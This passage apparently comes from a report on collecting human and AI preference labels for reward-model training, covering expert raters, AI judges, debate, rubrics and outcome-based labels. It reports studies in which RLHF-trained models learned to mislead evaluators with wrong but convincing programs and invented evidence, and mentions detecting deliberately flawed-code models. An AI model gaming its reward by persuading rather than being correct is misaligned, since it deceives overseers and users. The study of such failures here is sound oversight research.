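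Unpredictable wording in a policy's responses is a poor sign that a prompt is difficult. Responses to "Write a poem about the sea" vary greatly in wording but may all be about equally good. A rule that favors prompts with unpredictable responses, like the one Oh and colleagues tested, can select many prompts of this kind.

### Several policies and synthesized pairs

Developers can also compare responses from different models, or from one model under different settings. These pairs differ more in quality, but also in tone, length and formatting. Suppose one model always uses bullet points, another never does, and the first wins 80% of their comparisons. A reward model that learned only to recognise bullet points would reach 80% accuracy on these pairs. Reinforcement learning with that reward model would then fill the policy's answers with bullet points.

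Developers can reduce this risk by including pairs in which both responses come from the same model, so that the model's style can't predict the winner. They can also rewrite both responses in a common format before raters see them. Using earlier versions of the same policy, as Bai and colleagues did, keeps the styles more similar, but the older versions may mostly contribute mistakes that the current policy no longer makes.

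Developers can also construct pairs that differ in a specific way. Bıyık and colleagues tested a selection method that favours pairs differing mainly in one feature, because such questions may be easier to interpret. For text, a developer could ask a model to rewrite an answer with a single change, such as removing a caveat or adding a factual error. If raters then prefer one version, that change is probably the reason.

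However, if only the worse response is rewritten, the reward model may learn to recognise slightly awkward edits instead of factual errors. Having a model rewrite both responses, with the error added to only one, removes the most obvious clue to which is worse. The planted errors also need to resemble those the policy makes, or the reward model will learn to recognise mistakes that rarely occur.

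### Comparisons across prompts

Raters normally compare two responses to the same prompt. They could instead compare responses to different prompts, judging, for example, whether one response answers a question about boiling eggs better than another summarizes a news article. The formula for training a reward model works just as well for such pairs, and their quality can differ widely even if all the responses to each prompt are alike.

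Sun and colleagues proved that comparing random responses across prompts gives labels that are, on average, at least as accurate as comparing random responses to one prompt. The proof requires three conditions:

- The quality of responses to each prompt follows a distribution with a single peak and symmetric sides. Its centre and width can vary between prompts, but its basic shape can't.
- A rater's accuracy depends only on the quality gap, even when the prompts differ.
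- Accuracy rises smoothly with the gap, with each further increase in the gap helping no more than the one before.

Suppose the quality of responses to one prompt is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average quality varies normally between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.7. Raters who follow the Bradley-Terry formula would then pick the better response 67.5% of the time when both responses answer the same prompt, and about 78% of the time when they answer different prompts.

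The second condition is the least realistic. Comparing an egg recipe with a news summary requires a common standard, and raters may use different standards. The third condition excludes raters who guess below a sharp threshold, because their accuracy stays flat and then jumps at the threshold.

More accurate labels aren't necessarily more useful either. Much of the extra gap arises because some prompts are easier to answer well, and a policy can't choose its prompts. Adding the same amount to every response's score for a given prompt doesn't change which responses reinforcement learning favours. A reward model could therefore predict cross-prompt choices well by learning which prompts are easy, yet learn little about which response to each prompt is better.

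The experiments in *Reviving The Classics* partly answer this objection. Cross-prompt pairs usually made learning more efficient, even though the researchers tested the reward model on ordering responses to the same prompt. The gain was largest for the rule that selects pairs with predictions closest to 50%. But the labels again came from reward models, which score every response on one scale, so cross-prompt comparisons are no harder for them than ordinary ones. Before sending many cross-prompt pairs to people, a developer should measure the agreement rate on a small sample.

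## What expert raters add, and where they stop agreeing

Developers can choose both which pairs to compare and who compares them. Specialists can notice differences that other people miss, but their labels cost far more, and specialists often disagree with each other about strong work.

### What expertise can change

In the formula for biased raters, expertise can raise a rater's sensitivity to quality, reduce the bias, or both. In the earlier example, A is better by 0.5, but B is longer and gets an undeserved advantage of 0.8, so ordinary raters pick A 43% of the time. A specialist who is twice as sensitive to quality but likes length just as much picks A 55% of the time. So does a specialist with ordinary sensitivity and a length bias of 0.3. The majority of 101 specialists of either kind is right about 84% of the time, compared with 7% for 101 ordinary raters.

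Specialists add information partly by spending more time on each pair. To find a security flaw, a rater has to know what to look for and also read the code closely or run it. A programmer who skims both programs may do no better than a lay rater. A fair test of expertise would therefore give specialists and lay raters the same pairs, tools and amount of time.

A study comparing expert raters with crowdworkers would need an independent way to establish which response is better, such as planting an error in one of them, because agreement between the two groups doesn't show who is right. In Bai and colleagues' project, Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of pairs. If errors are independent and all pairs are equally hard, both groups could be right about 75% of the time, or one group could be right 95% of the time and the other 64%.

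Careful grading by people who know the work can separate models that score similarly on benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

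### An hour per comparison

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has the largest body of specialist comparisons. It is an OpenAI benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, and a typical task takes a professional seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, specialists in the relevant occupation read the request and up to 17 reference files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work by models and by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and specialists agreed with one another 71% of the time.

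That agreement rate is no higher than the 72.6% among the contractors who rated responses for InstructGPT in 2022. The specialists may still have judged better, because the work they compared was much stronger and more complex. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

The specialists' reasons suggest that only some of their choices depended on expertise. When they preferred the human's work, the most common reason was that the model hadn't fully followed the instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, and over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, which anyone could see. It takes more knowledge to notice a wrong calculation or a misused reference file. Specialists also considered style and appearance, and competent people can reasonably differ on both. The comparisons may not have been fully blind, since Claude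 often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes named itself.

Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the specialists 66% of the time, five points less than the specialists agreed with one another. The difference in accuracy may be larger. If all pairs are equally hard, each specialist is right 82% of the time, by the earlier calculation, and the grader about 75%. If the specialists agree on every obvious pair and guess on the rest, they get all the obvious pairs right and the grader gets about 88% of them. Both calculations are rough because the benchmark allowed ties.

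### Scoring, discussion and revision

In *TASTE*, which shares its name with the graphic-design dataset mentioned earlier, Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to judge research proposals. This is a difficult case for expert raters because nobody can look up which proposal is better.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals of 200 to 250 words for each of 45 prompts. A prompt described a research problem, such as defences against malicious instructions that pass every test but fail in real use. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience took part, four on each prompt. They followed the same steps for each group of five prompts:

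1. Each researcher worked alone for 90 minutes, scoring every proposal from 1 to 5 and marking their confidence on each prompt as weak, medium or strong.
2. The four researchers split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements for 60 minutes.
3. Each researcher revised their own scores and confidence.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. The table excludes ties and gives the number of comparisons in brackets.

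| Preferences included | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All, same prompt | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |
| Strong confidence, same prompt | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| Strong confidence, scores at least 2 apart, same prompt | 46% (26) | 83% (18) |
| Strong confidence, scores at least 2 apart, different prompts | 59% (270) | 79% (135) |

The headline improvement in agreement, from 53% to 68%, combines discussion with a filter for strong confidence. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which went from 53% to 49% across all preferences. But confidence predicted agreement better after discussion, when researchers agreed with the other pair on 68% of the preferences they felt strongly about and about 44% of the others, compared with 59% and 52% before.

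Filtering for strong confidence may favor preferences from better-informed researchers or preferences on easier pairs. Researchers rated their confidence for a whole prompt, so a strong rating could mean that the researcher knew the topic well or that one proposal was obviously better than the others. The published percentages don't distinguish between these explanations.

### What discussion added

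Researchers who talk to each other may agree more simply because one gives way. *TASTE* guards against this because the other pair of researchers took no part in the conversation. Conformity is harder to rule out in the OpenAI summarization project, where agreement rose to about 95% after discussion. Even in *TASTE*, both pairs could have moved towards opinions that are popular in the field but wrong.

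Some evidence suggests that discussion corrected real mistakes. Baig and colleagues used Claude Fable 5 to classify the causes of 129 disagreements from conversation transcripts. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 6%, both found the text confusing, and in 9%, one didn't know of relevant earlier work. A partner can often clear up these problems, which together accounted for about a third of the disagreements.

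Misreadings could also explain the third row of the table, where a two-point gap in a confident researcher's scores did not predict the other pair's preference before discussion but predicted it well afterward. A researcher who misunderstands a proposal may score it far too low and create a large but false gap.

The researchers also averaged partners' scores for the preferences marked as confident before discussion. These averaged scores agreed with the other pair 57% of the time, compared with 68% for confident preferences after discussion. This suggests that discussion did more than cancel out random errors.

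The samples are small, however. The rise from 59% to 68% and the advantage over averaging are each only about one standard error. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 confident comparisons after discussion, and that researcher's agreement rose only from 59% to 62%. The other six who gave confident preferences supplied two to eight each. The larger jumps for two-point gaps are more persuasive, but they are based on few same-prompt pairs, and the cross-prompt comparisons reuse the same scores many times. A cleaner test would fix the pairs in advance and follow them through discussion.

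Discussion is less useful when experts understand a proposal equally well but still want different things. In 23% of the disagreements, the researchers had different expectations, such as how well a technique would work on new problems. In another 21%, they gave different weight to importance, practicality and novelty. In one conversation, a researcher preferred a simple check of whether attacks on a model's safeguards leave detectable traces because it was a natural first step, while her partner thought it lacked novelty. They listened to each other and kept their original rankings. More expertise wouldn't necessarily resolve this kind of disagreement, and a single label wouldn't show why they disagreed.

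### From 68% to 77%

The final step in building the benchmark mostly removed close pairs. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart after discussion. Excluding close pairs raises agreement even if nobody's judgement improves.

They also added comparisons between proposals for different prompts, inferred from each proposal's score on a shared scale. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. The result was 92 pairs, 74 of them across prompts, with an estimated agreement of 77%. At most 18 of the 135 possible same-prompt pairs from the 45 prompts remained. The benchmark therefore measures agreement on proposals that at least one expert considered far apart, and provides little evidence about close ones.

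Cross-prompt agreement was only about four points lower than same-prompt agreement at either minimum gap. That is encouraging for developers who want to compare responses across prompts, but the researchers derived the preferences from separate scores and never directly compared proposals from different prompts.

This also made agreement harder to estimate. Often no researcher in the other discussion pairs had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal at random from the researchers available. This adds noise, because one score might come from a harsh rater and the other from a generous one. Their summary of *TASTE* also gives the more usual measure, which uses only researchers who scored both proposals. Agreement rises to 83% on that measure, but it covers only 50 of the 92 pairs, so the increase could come from less noise or from easier pairs.

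The 77% also depends on which pairs were included. When the researchers varied which pairs they removed to meet the limit of ten, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. Without the four most frequent proposals, 52 pairs remained and agreement was about 70%. The other researchers had a majority preference on 79 pairs, and it contradicted the benchmark's label on 16 of them.

Agreement was much lower in a separate collection, where researchers neither discussed their ratings nor stated their confidence. They compared proposals from the same system with rewritten proposals by people. Each side won about half the time, but the raters also agreed with one another only about half the time. Random choices would produce the same win rate whatever the quality of the proposals, so the result is weak evidence that the two sides were equally good.

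### How models did on the same pairs

Baig and colleagues asked 19 models which proposal in each pair the researcher had scored higher. The best, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of pairs, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. The lowest score was 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and 48%, close to chance, although both were among the best models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

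With 92 independent pairs, random guessing scores between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases. If 19 models all guessed, the best would score about 60% on average, so Fable 5's result on its own is weak evidence that it can judge proposals. Its accuracy also rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and it scored 62% on the 52 pairs without the most frequent proposals, which is some further evidence.

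Fable 5 was right on 69% of the cross-prompt pairs but 60% overall, which implies that it got only about four of the 18 same-prompt pairs right, well below chance. This is probably because models favoured the proposal that answered the prompt more directly, although they, like the researchers, were told not to focus on that. Hiding the prompt raised the models' accuracy on same-prompt pairs by 17 points.

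The models also seemed to weigh the proposals' strengths differently than the researchers did. When five models rated which proposal in each pair was more novel, their ratings correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51. But these novelty ratings were almost unrelated to the models' own choices, which mostly followed their ratings of importance. Training a model to match the researchers' labels might therefore teach it the researchers' priorities. Those priorities may not be typical of the field, since one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels.

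The 60% and 77% figures aren't quite comparable, because the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models had not. The researchers were also short of time, with about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it.

The labels also don't show which projects would succeed. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested a related skill, choosing experiments, by its results. Models and human experts designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent carried them out. The best expert attempt used 2.3 times as much computing time on experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same results (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Choosing the next experiment is different from judging a proposal, so the findings don't conflict. But a model that disagrees with expert preferences may still do good research, and results, where available, are a better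 standard than an expert's opinion.

### When one expert label is worth several cheap ones

Suppose a specialist is twice as sensitive as an ordinary rater and neither is biased. When two responses are close in quality, information grows with the square of sensitivity, so one specialist label carries about as much information as four ordinary labels. The advantage shrinks as the quality gap widens, because ordinary raters already get most of those pairs right. The last column compares the information in one specialist label with the information in ordinary labels on separate pairs with the same gap.

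| Quality gap | Ordinary rater is right | Specialist is right | Ordinary labels worth one specialist label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 55% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% | 1.3 |

A specialist is more valuable to a developer who needs to settle one particular pair. At a gap of 2, matching the specialist's 98% takes a majority vote of five ordinary raters, because each additional vote on the same pair adds less than the one before.

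Now suppose the specialist takes an hour at $120, while an ordinary rater takes ten minutes at $24 an hour. The specialist's label then costs 30 times as much, $120 against $4. On very close pairs, the specialist would have to be about 5.5 times as sensitive to justify the price. At a gap of 0.5, no specialist could be good enough. A label carries at most one bit about which response is better, and an ordinary label at this gap carries 0.044 bits, so even a perfect judge's label is worth only 23 ordinary ones.

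Small quality gaps are therefore a weak reason to hire expensive experts, and large gaps that ordinary raters can't see are a much stronger one. In the earlier example of a program with a hidden security flaw, the true gap was 5 but ordinary raters' sensitivity was 0.02. A specialist with a sensitivity of 1 would be right 99% of the time, and one of the specialist's labels would be worth more than 500 ordinary ones. If ordinary raters are guessing, or most of them share a bias towards the worse response, no number of their labels can replace the specialist's.

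A developer can run a small trial to find pairs where specialists' judgments add information. Specialists and ordinary raters judge the same sample, and the developer checks whether disagreements between the two groups cluster around particular topics or kinds of error. If ordinary raters split evenly on medical answers while specialists mostly agree, the specialists have probably noticed a difference that the others missed. If specialists also split evenly, paying for more of their labels is unlikely to help.

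Discussion and confidence filters also take more time. In *TASTE*, discussion raised the time per prompt by two-thirds, and only about a fifth of the revised preferences carried strong confidence. Each of those took about nine times as much researcher time as an unfiltered preference before discussion. If errors are independent and pairs within each group are equally hard, agreement rates of 53% and 68% correspond to accuracies of 62% and 80%, so each strongly confident label carries about six times as much information. The procedure would then yield less information per hour, making it a poor choice for training data, but 53% is so close to chance that the true information ratio could be far higher. The extra time is easier to justify for a benchmark, because wrong labels distort every later result.

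### Dividing a budget between kinds of label

Developers can combine cheap and expensive labels. Dong, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, studied how to divide a fixed budget between true answers and pairwise preferences when an AI model has already supplied provisional labels. Their method learns which items should receive which kind of label to minimize the variance of the final estimate. They proved that the method is the best possible with enough data, and that it remains reliable even when some of its intermediate estimates are wrong.

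A simpler version of the problem shows what the right division depends on. Suppose a developer wants to know how often specialists would prefer a new policy's responses to an old policy's. Ordinary raters judge many pairs, specialists judge a random subset of them, and the developer uses the subset to correct the ordinary raters' errors. If each response wins about half the time, the correlation between the two kinds of label is

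r = 2 × (agreement between ordinary raters and specialists) − 1

The best share of pairs to send to specialists is

√((1 − r²) / r² × cost of an ordinary label / cost of a specialist label)

The table shows how much this saves compared with using specialists alone for an equally precise estimate.

| Ordinary raters' agreement with specialists | Saving if an ordinary label costs 1/30 as much | Saving if ordinary labels are free |
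|---|---|---|
| 66% | None | 10% |
| 75% | 8% | 25% |
| 90% | 44% | 64% |

When cheap raters agree with specialists on 90% of pairs, specialists need to judge only about one pair in seven. At 66%, the rate at which Patwardhan and colleagues' automated grader matched specialists, cheap labels would save only a tenth of the budget even if they were free. More of an evaluation budget should therefore go to specialists as responses improve and cheap raters agree with them less.

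Training a reward model is different because the model can learn features that specialists also value by combining ordinary raters' cheap labels on thousands of pairs. A developer could train on these labels first, then use specialist labels to correct the reward model where the two groups disagree. Some of the specialist labels must come from randomly chosen pairs, or the developer won't find the errors that ordinary raters make with confidence.

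## Supervising a model when raters cannot see which response is better

An even split among raters is harmless if the remaining differences between the two responses wouldn't matter to the user even after a thorough check, as with two equally charming birthday poems. The developer can then stop collecting comparisons. The split is dangerous if one response is much better but raters can't tell, as when one of two programs has a hidden security flaw. In that case, the votes no longer measure quality, and the developer needs better information from another source.

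Extra time or better tools sometimes expose the flaw, as described earlier. But if raters still split evenly after every available check, the two responses may be equally good, or one may have a flaw that the raters cannot see.

### Training rewards what persuades

When raters can't see a difference in quality, they choose based on something else, and training amplifies that preference. Suppose a policy writes a safe program 90% of the time and a neater but insecure one 10% of the time. Raters miss the flaw, and 60% of them prefer the neater program. With a drift penalty of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the insecure program by about 58, as in the synonym example. The trained policy then writes the insecure program 87% of the time, which the raters see as an improvement.

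Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training has this effect on people. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known right answers:

- In question answering, the model chose one of two answers about a long passage and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them.
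- In programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests.

For question answering, one reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because the students wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

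| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness barely changed. In the second row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

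Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's output and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't simply trying less hard. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. These programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read. In question answering, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

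Training directly on correctness instead made answers more accurate, and they misled evaluators far less often, so the flawed rewards probably caused much of the effect. But the question-answering setup may have exaggerated it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and Llama 2, the underlying model, handles only 4,096 at a time. A model that can't read the whole passage can improve its accuracy only so much, so persuading evaluators becomes the easier way to earn reward.

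The models were small by today's standards, and the evaluators judged single outputs under tight time limits rather than comparing pairs. The experiment is evidence that the failure can happen under fairly normal training, but it should not be read as an estimate of how often it happens now. It also covered the easier kind of invisible error, since people without a time limit had already established the right answers.

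Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activations. A similar detector had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Wen's detector did little better than chance on the programs from ordinary training. A supervision method that passes a test with planted errors can therefore still miss the errors that ordinary training produces.

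### AI judges

An AI judge can read a long document in full, apply the same instructions thousands of times and draw on specialist knowledge that an ordinary rater lacks. Its preferences add information only if it detects things that raters miss, and a judge trained on similar text and human preferences may miss the same flaws.

Judges may agree because they make the same mistakes. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) had two people and five AI judges decide whether later astronomy papers had answered earlier research questions. On 90 items, the two people agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.17, while frontier models agreed with one another at 0.60. The models' agreement with one of the two people, a professional annotator, was between 0.17 and 0.26, about the same as the other person's.

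The models may share errors, or they may have read vague categories in the same way. Mao blames the categories rather than the judges. Either way, agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, and adding models to a panel helps less than adding people who err independently. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five judges reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.5 independent judges would. Adding more such judges would never reduce it more than 1.7 independent judges would.

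Choosing judges from different developers may help, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) notes that earlier research found that judges from different model families err in the same directions. However, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different families tracked human raters better than one large judge did.

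AI judges can also recognise and prefer their own responses, according to research cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*. A developer who has a model compare its own responses with human ones could therefore train it away from the better examples. Later research linked this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, so a judge from another model family could still favour machine-written prose.

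*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) found a related preference when GPT-4.1 scored 70 research proposals by student teams. GPT-4.1 gave higher scores to proposals written with AI help than to those written without it, while human reviewers scored the two groups about the same. The groups mostly worked on different questions, so GPT-4.1 may have preferred some of the topics. Of the models tested, GPT-4.1 gave scores closest to the human ones, but it often ranked the proposals differently. A judge can therefore give scores at about the right level and still pick the wrong response in a pair.

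### How many human labels an AI judge can save

A developer can correct an AI judge's average error with a small set of trusted labels, much as specialists' labels corrected ordinary raters' errors in the last section. If the judge grades 10,000 answers and people grade 300 others, the developer has the judge grade those 300 too, measures its average error against the people's grades, and subtracts that error from the judge's average grade on the 10,000.

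Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much this can save. If r is the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones, no unbiased method can cut the number of trusted labels by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − r²)

When the judge agrees with the true grades no more often than the model answers correctly, r² is at most 0.5, so the developer still needs at least half as many trusted labels as before, even with unlimited AI judgements.

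A judge can rank two models in the wrong order when both are more accurate than it is. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Models A and B get all of those right, plus some that the judge gets wrong, for totals of 85% and 90%. The judge marks an answer correct when it matches the judge's own, so it gives A 95% and B 90%. Each extra correct answer lowers a model's score because it differs from the judge's answer, so A ranks above B even though B is more accurate.

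High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving either. If a model is right 90% of the time and a judge marks a random 90% of its answers as correct, the judge agrees with the true grades 82% of the time but provides no information about which answers are correct.

When models are compared in pairs, a model's score is its win rate. Two evenly matched models each win about half the time, and any useful judge agrees with trusted raters more often than that, so the condition for the limit isn't met. The formula in the last section then gives r = 2 × agreement − 1, so the judge must agree with trusted raters on more than about 85% of pairs to save more than half the labels. Results on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons with expert votes, are consistent with this. GPT-4 agreed with the experts about 85% of the time, and the possible saving approached half for some models but never reached it.

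Larger savings are possible when judging is easier than answering. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to a factor of four. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with right-or-wrong grades, savings exceeded half only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

All of this concerns measuring a model's average performance. A judge's errors are harder to correct in training, because subtracting its average error doesn't change which response it rewards. If the judge prefers insecure programs because they are neater, the policy will learn to write insecure programs even if the developer knows exactly how often the judge is wrong.

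*Noisy but Valid* (2026) recommends measuring how often a judge passes bad outputs and fails good ones on a small labelled set. When trusted labels don't exist, a developer can still find some failures:

- Plant an error in one copy of a response and see whether the judge notices.
- Swap the order of the responses, or have another model rewrite both. A verdict that changes didn't depend on their content.
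- Compare two judges. If they choose different winners on 30% of pairs and no pair is a tie, they must be wrong on at least 15% of pairs on average.

Disagreement between judges proves that some verdicts are wrong, but agreement doesn't prove that any are right.

### Critiques and debate

A rater who would need an hour to find a flaw may need only a minute to confirm it once a critique identifies it. In the earlier example of a hidden security flaw, only 52% of ordinary raters chose the safe program. A critique that pointed them to the vulnerable line could make them as reliable as the specialist, who was right 99% of the time.

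*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes a model that OpenAI researchers trained to review code. Reviewers preferred its critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

False criticism is a particular risk when both responses are good. A critic that always reports a flaw can produce a confident preference between two equally good responses, and the preferred response may simply be the one with the less persuasive critique.

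In a debate, two models argue for different answers, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate with judges who couldn't read the passage the questions were about. Human judges were 88% accurate with debate and 60% accurate without help, while AI judges were 76% and 48% accurate. The debaters could quote the passage, which gave the judges evidence they otherwise lacked.

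The questions came from QuALITY, which Wen and colleagues also used. A single model trained to win approval misled people even though they had the passage, whereas opposing models helped people who did not have it. The models and conditions differed in many ways, but the contrast supports the idea that an opponent protects a judge from one-sided arguments.

Debate helps less when the judge already has all the information but lacks the skill to use it. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat direct answering when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics and logic. Supervising excellent responses often resembles these other tasks more, since the rater can read both responses in full and still not know which is better. Wen and colleagues add that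 researchers have rarely tested such help on errors that training has made misleading.

To check a debate without knowing the right answer, a developer can have the debaters swap sides. If the judge picks the same debater both times, the verdict depended on debating skill. The swap won't reveal a mistake that both debaters share. Critics need a different test, in which the developer gives them pairs of nearly identical responses, one with a planted error. A critic fails if it misses the error or flags a problem in the clean copy. If a critic claims that a program crashes on some input, the developer can check the claim by running the program on that input.

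### Rubrics and checkable parts

A rubric turns one overall judgement into smaller ones. An expert can write down once that a medical answer must mention urgent imaging, and people or models without that expertise can then check thousands of answers for it. The rubric refinement described earlier separated great responses that had tied in this way.

A program can check some criteria without any judgement, by running tests, recalculating a total or looking up whether a citation exists. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that carry out such checks before giving a verdict. An ordinary AI judge works only from the response and any context the developer supplies.

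The list's weakness is what it omits. Wen and colleagues' programming reward was checkable, but it failed because it covered only two simple tests. In one example, a wrong program from the trained model passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the full set, and the evaluators caught it with their first test. Mahmoud and colleagues' more recent experiment with rubrics, described earlier, had a similar problem.

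Adding up criteria can also hide a decisive failure. A program that meets nine out of ten equally weighted criteria scores 90%, even if the one it fails is that it must not leak passwords. Epoch AI's tests illustrate the difference between meeting criteria and doing acceptable work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models earned about two-thirds of the rubric's points on the organisation's own tasks. Yet when Hong later tested six models, as described earlier, none met the standard for employees. Developers can treat essential criteria as requirements, so that credit elsewhere cannot make up for missing one.

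Rubrics are also harder to write for the qualities that separate excellent responses. Raters can easily check whether a response cites the relevant trial, but judging whether it identifies the most important objection takes nearly as much skill as judging the whole response. Splitting that judgment into smaller rubric items may just reward responses that list many objections.

A developer can look for missing criteria by damaging a response in ways the rubric doesn't mention, such as making its explanation circular. If the score doesn't change, the rubric has a gap. The developer could also have two teams independently write rubrics for the same task, then train on one and measure progress with the other. If the score on the training rubric rises while the other stays flat or falls, the training rubric may be missing criteria. But if both teams overlook the same criterion, both scores may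 rise despite the gap.

### Outcomes

When nobody can tell which response is better at the time of the comparison, a developer can sometimes wait and see which one works better. For example, the developer can check whether a design survives later changes or whether an experiment produces a useful result.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, built 502 comparisons in this way from records of AI agents working on software and machine-learning research. Some came from two attempts at the same task that took different directions, only one of which succeeded. In one case, an agent copied a whole block of login settings into a program's configuration and failed the hidden tests because the block contained extra fields. Another agent copied only the five fields needed and passed. Others came from single attempts in which an agent abandoned one direction and succeeded with another.

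The researchers then asked 14 models to choose the better direction from the record up to that point. A model had to choose correctly with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The best model scored 59.7%. Average accuracy was 62.3% when the record already contained a decisive fact, but 21.0% when the evidence appeared only after substantial further work or a separate test. More reasoning barely changed the results of the two models tested with different reasoning budgets.

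Two other figures from the study appear to show how much outcomes add. In one group of 124 software questions, pairs of AI judges that saw only the two options agreed 51.7% of the time. When human reviewers learned the outcomes, 170 of their 172 clear judgements supported the labels.

The first figure is mostly a result of filtering. Four judges answered each question from the wording of the options alone, and they got 76% to 86% of the questions right. The researchers then removed every question that all four got right, leaving only questions that at least one judge had missed.

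Four judges form six pairs. If they split three to one between two options, three pairs agree (50%), and if they split evenly, two pairs agree (33%). Agreement on a filtered question can exceed 50% only if all four judges are wrong. An average of 51.7% is therefore about as high as agreement can be after filtering without many unanimous mistakes, and it doesn't show that judges who can't see the outcome are guessing.

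The second figure has a different problem. The reviewers saw the outcomes that determined the labels before deciding which direction had been better. People who know that one attempt passed its tests are likely to call its earlier decision wise, even if it succeeded by luck. The agreement is good evidence that the labels match the recorded results, but weaker evidence that the chosen direction was better at the time. The reviewers also gave no clear preference in 28 of their 200 judgements, and 30 of the 100 questions they reviewed had failed the filters and weren't in the benchmark.

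Luck matters most when the options are close. Suppose one direction succeeds 70% of the time and the other 50%. If a developer tries each once and keeps the cases where only one succeeds, the better direction wins 70% of them. With success rates of 70% and 65%, it wins only 56%. These percentages follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with the quality gap equal to the difference between the two directions' log odds of success. Judging by outcomes avoids a rater's blind spots, but it still takes many trials to tell which of two close options is better.

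Outcome labels can nonetheless train better judgement. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan and colleagues showed a 27-billion-parameter model the better direction and had it write out its reasoning. They then trained the same model to reproduce that reasoning without seeing the answer. On tasks outside its training data, it chose the better direction on 287 of 390 questions, up from 207. Its advice also raised another agent's success rate on 41 software tasks from 14.6% to 33.7%. The advice covered decisions where earlier agents had gone wrong on the same tasks, so a developer facing new tasks wouldn't know in advance which decisions need advice.

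Outcomes can also take years to appear and still need interpretation. Mao's astronomy study scored research questions by what later papers did with them, but its two human annotators barely agreed on whether those papers had answered the questions. Mao fixed 200 new questions in August 2026 to allow a cleaner test, and plans to score them against papers from 2027 to 2030. Nobody can adjust these questions to fit what happened, but the scoring will still need clearer categories.

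A developer can detect unreliable outcome labels by repeating both options from the same starting point and checking whether the winner stays the same. To test for hindsight bias, the developer could show one group of reviewers the true outcomes and another group the outcomes swapped. If both groups prefer whichever option appears to have succeeded, they are relying on the outcome instead of judging the options themselves. Repeated trials won't help if the outcome is a poor measure of quality, as when tests ignore security. To catch that, the developer needs a different measure that training didn't use, preferably one taken later.

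### From pairs that raters can judge to pairs they can't

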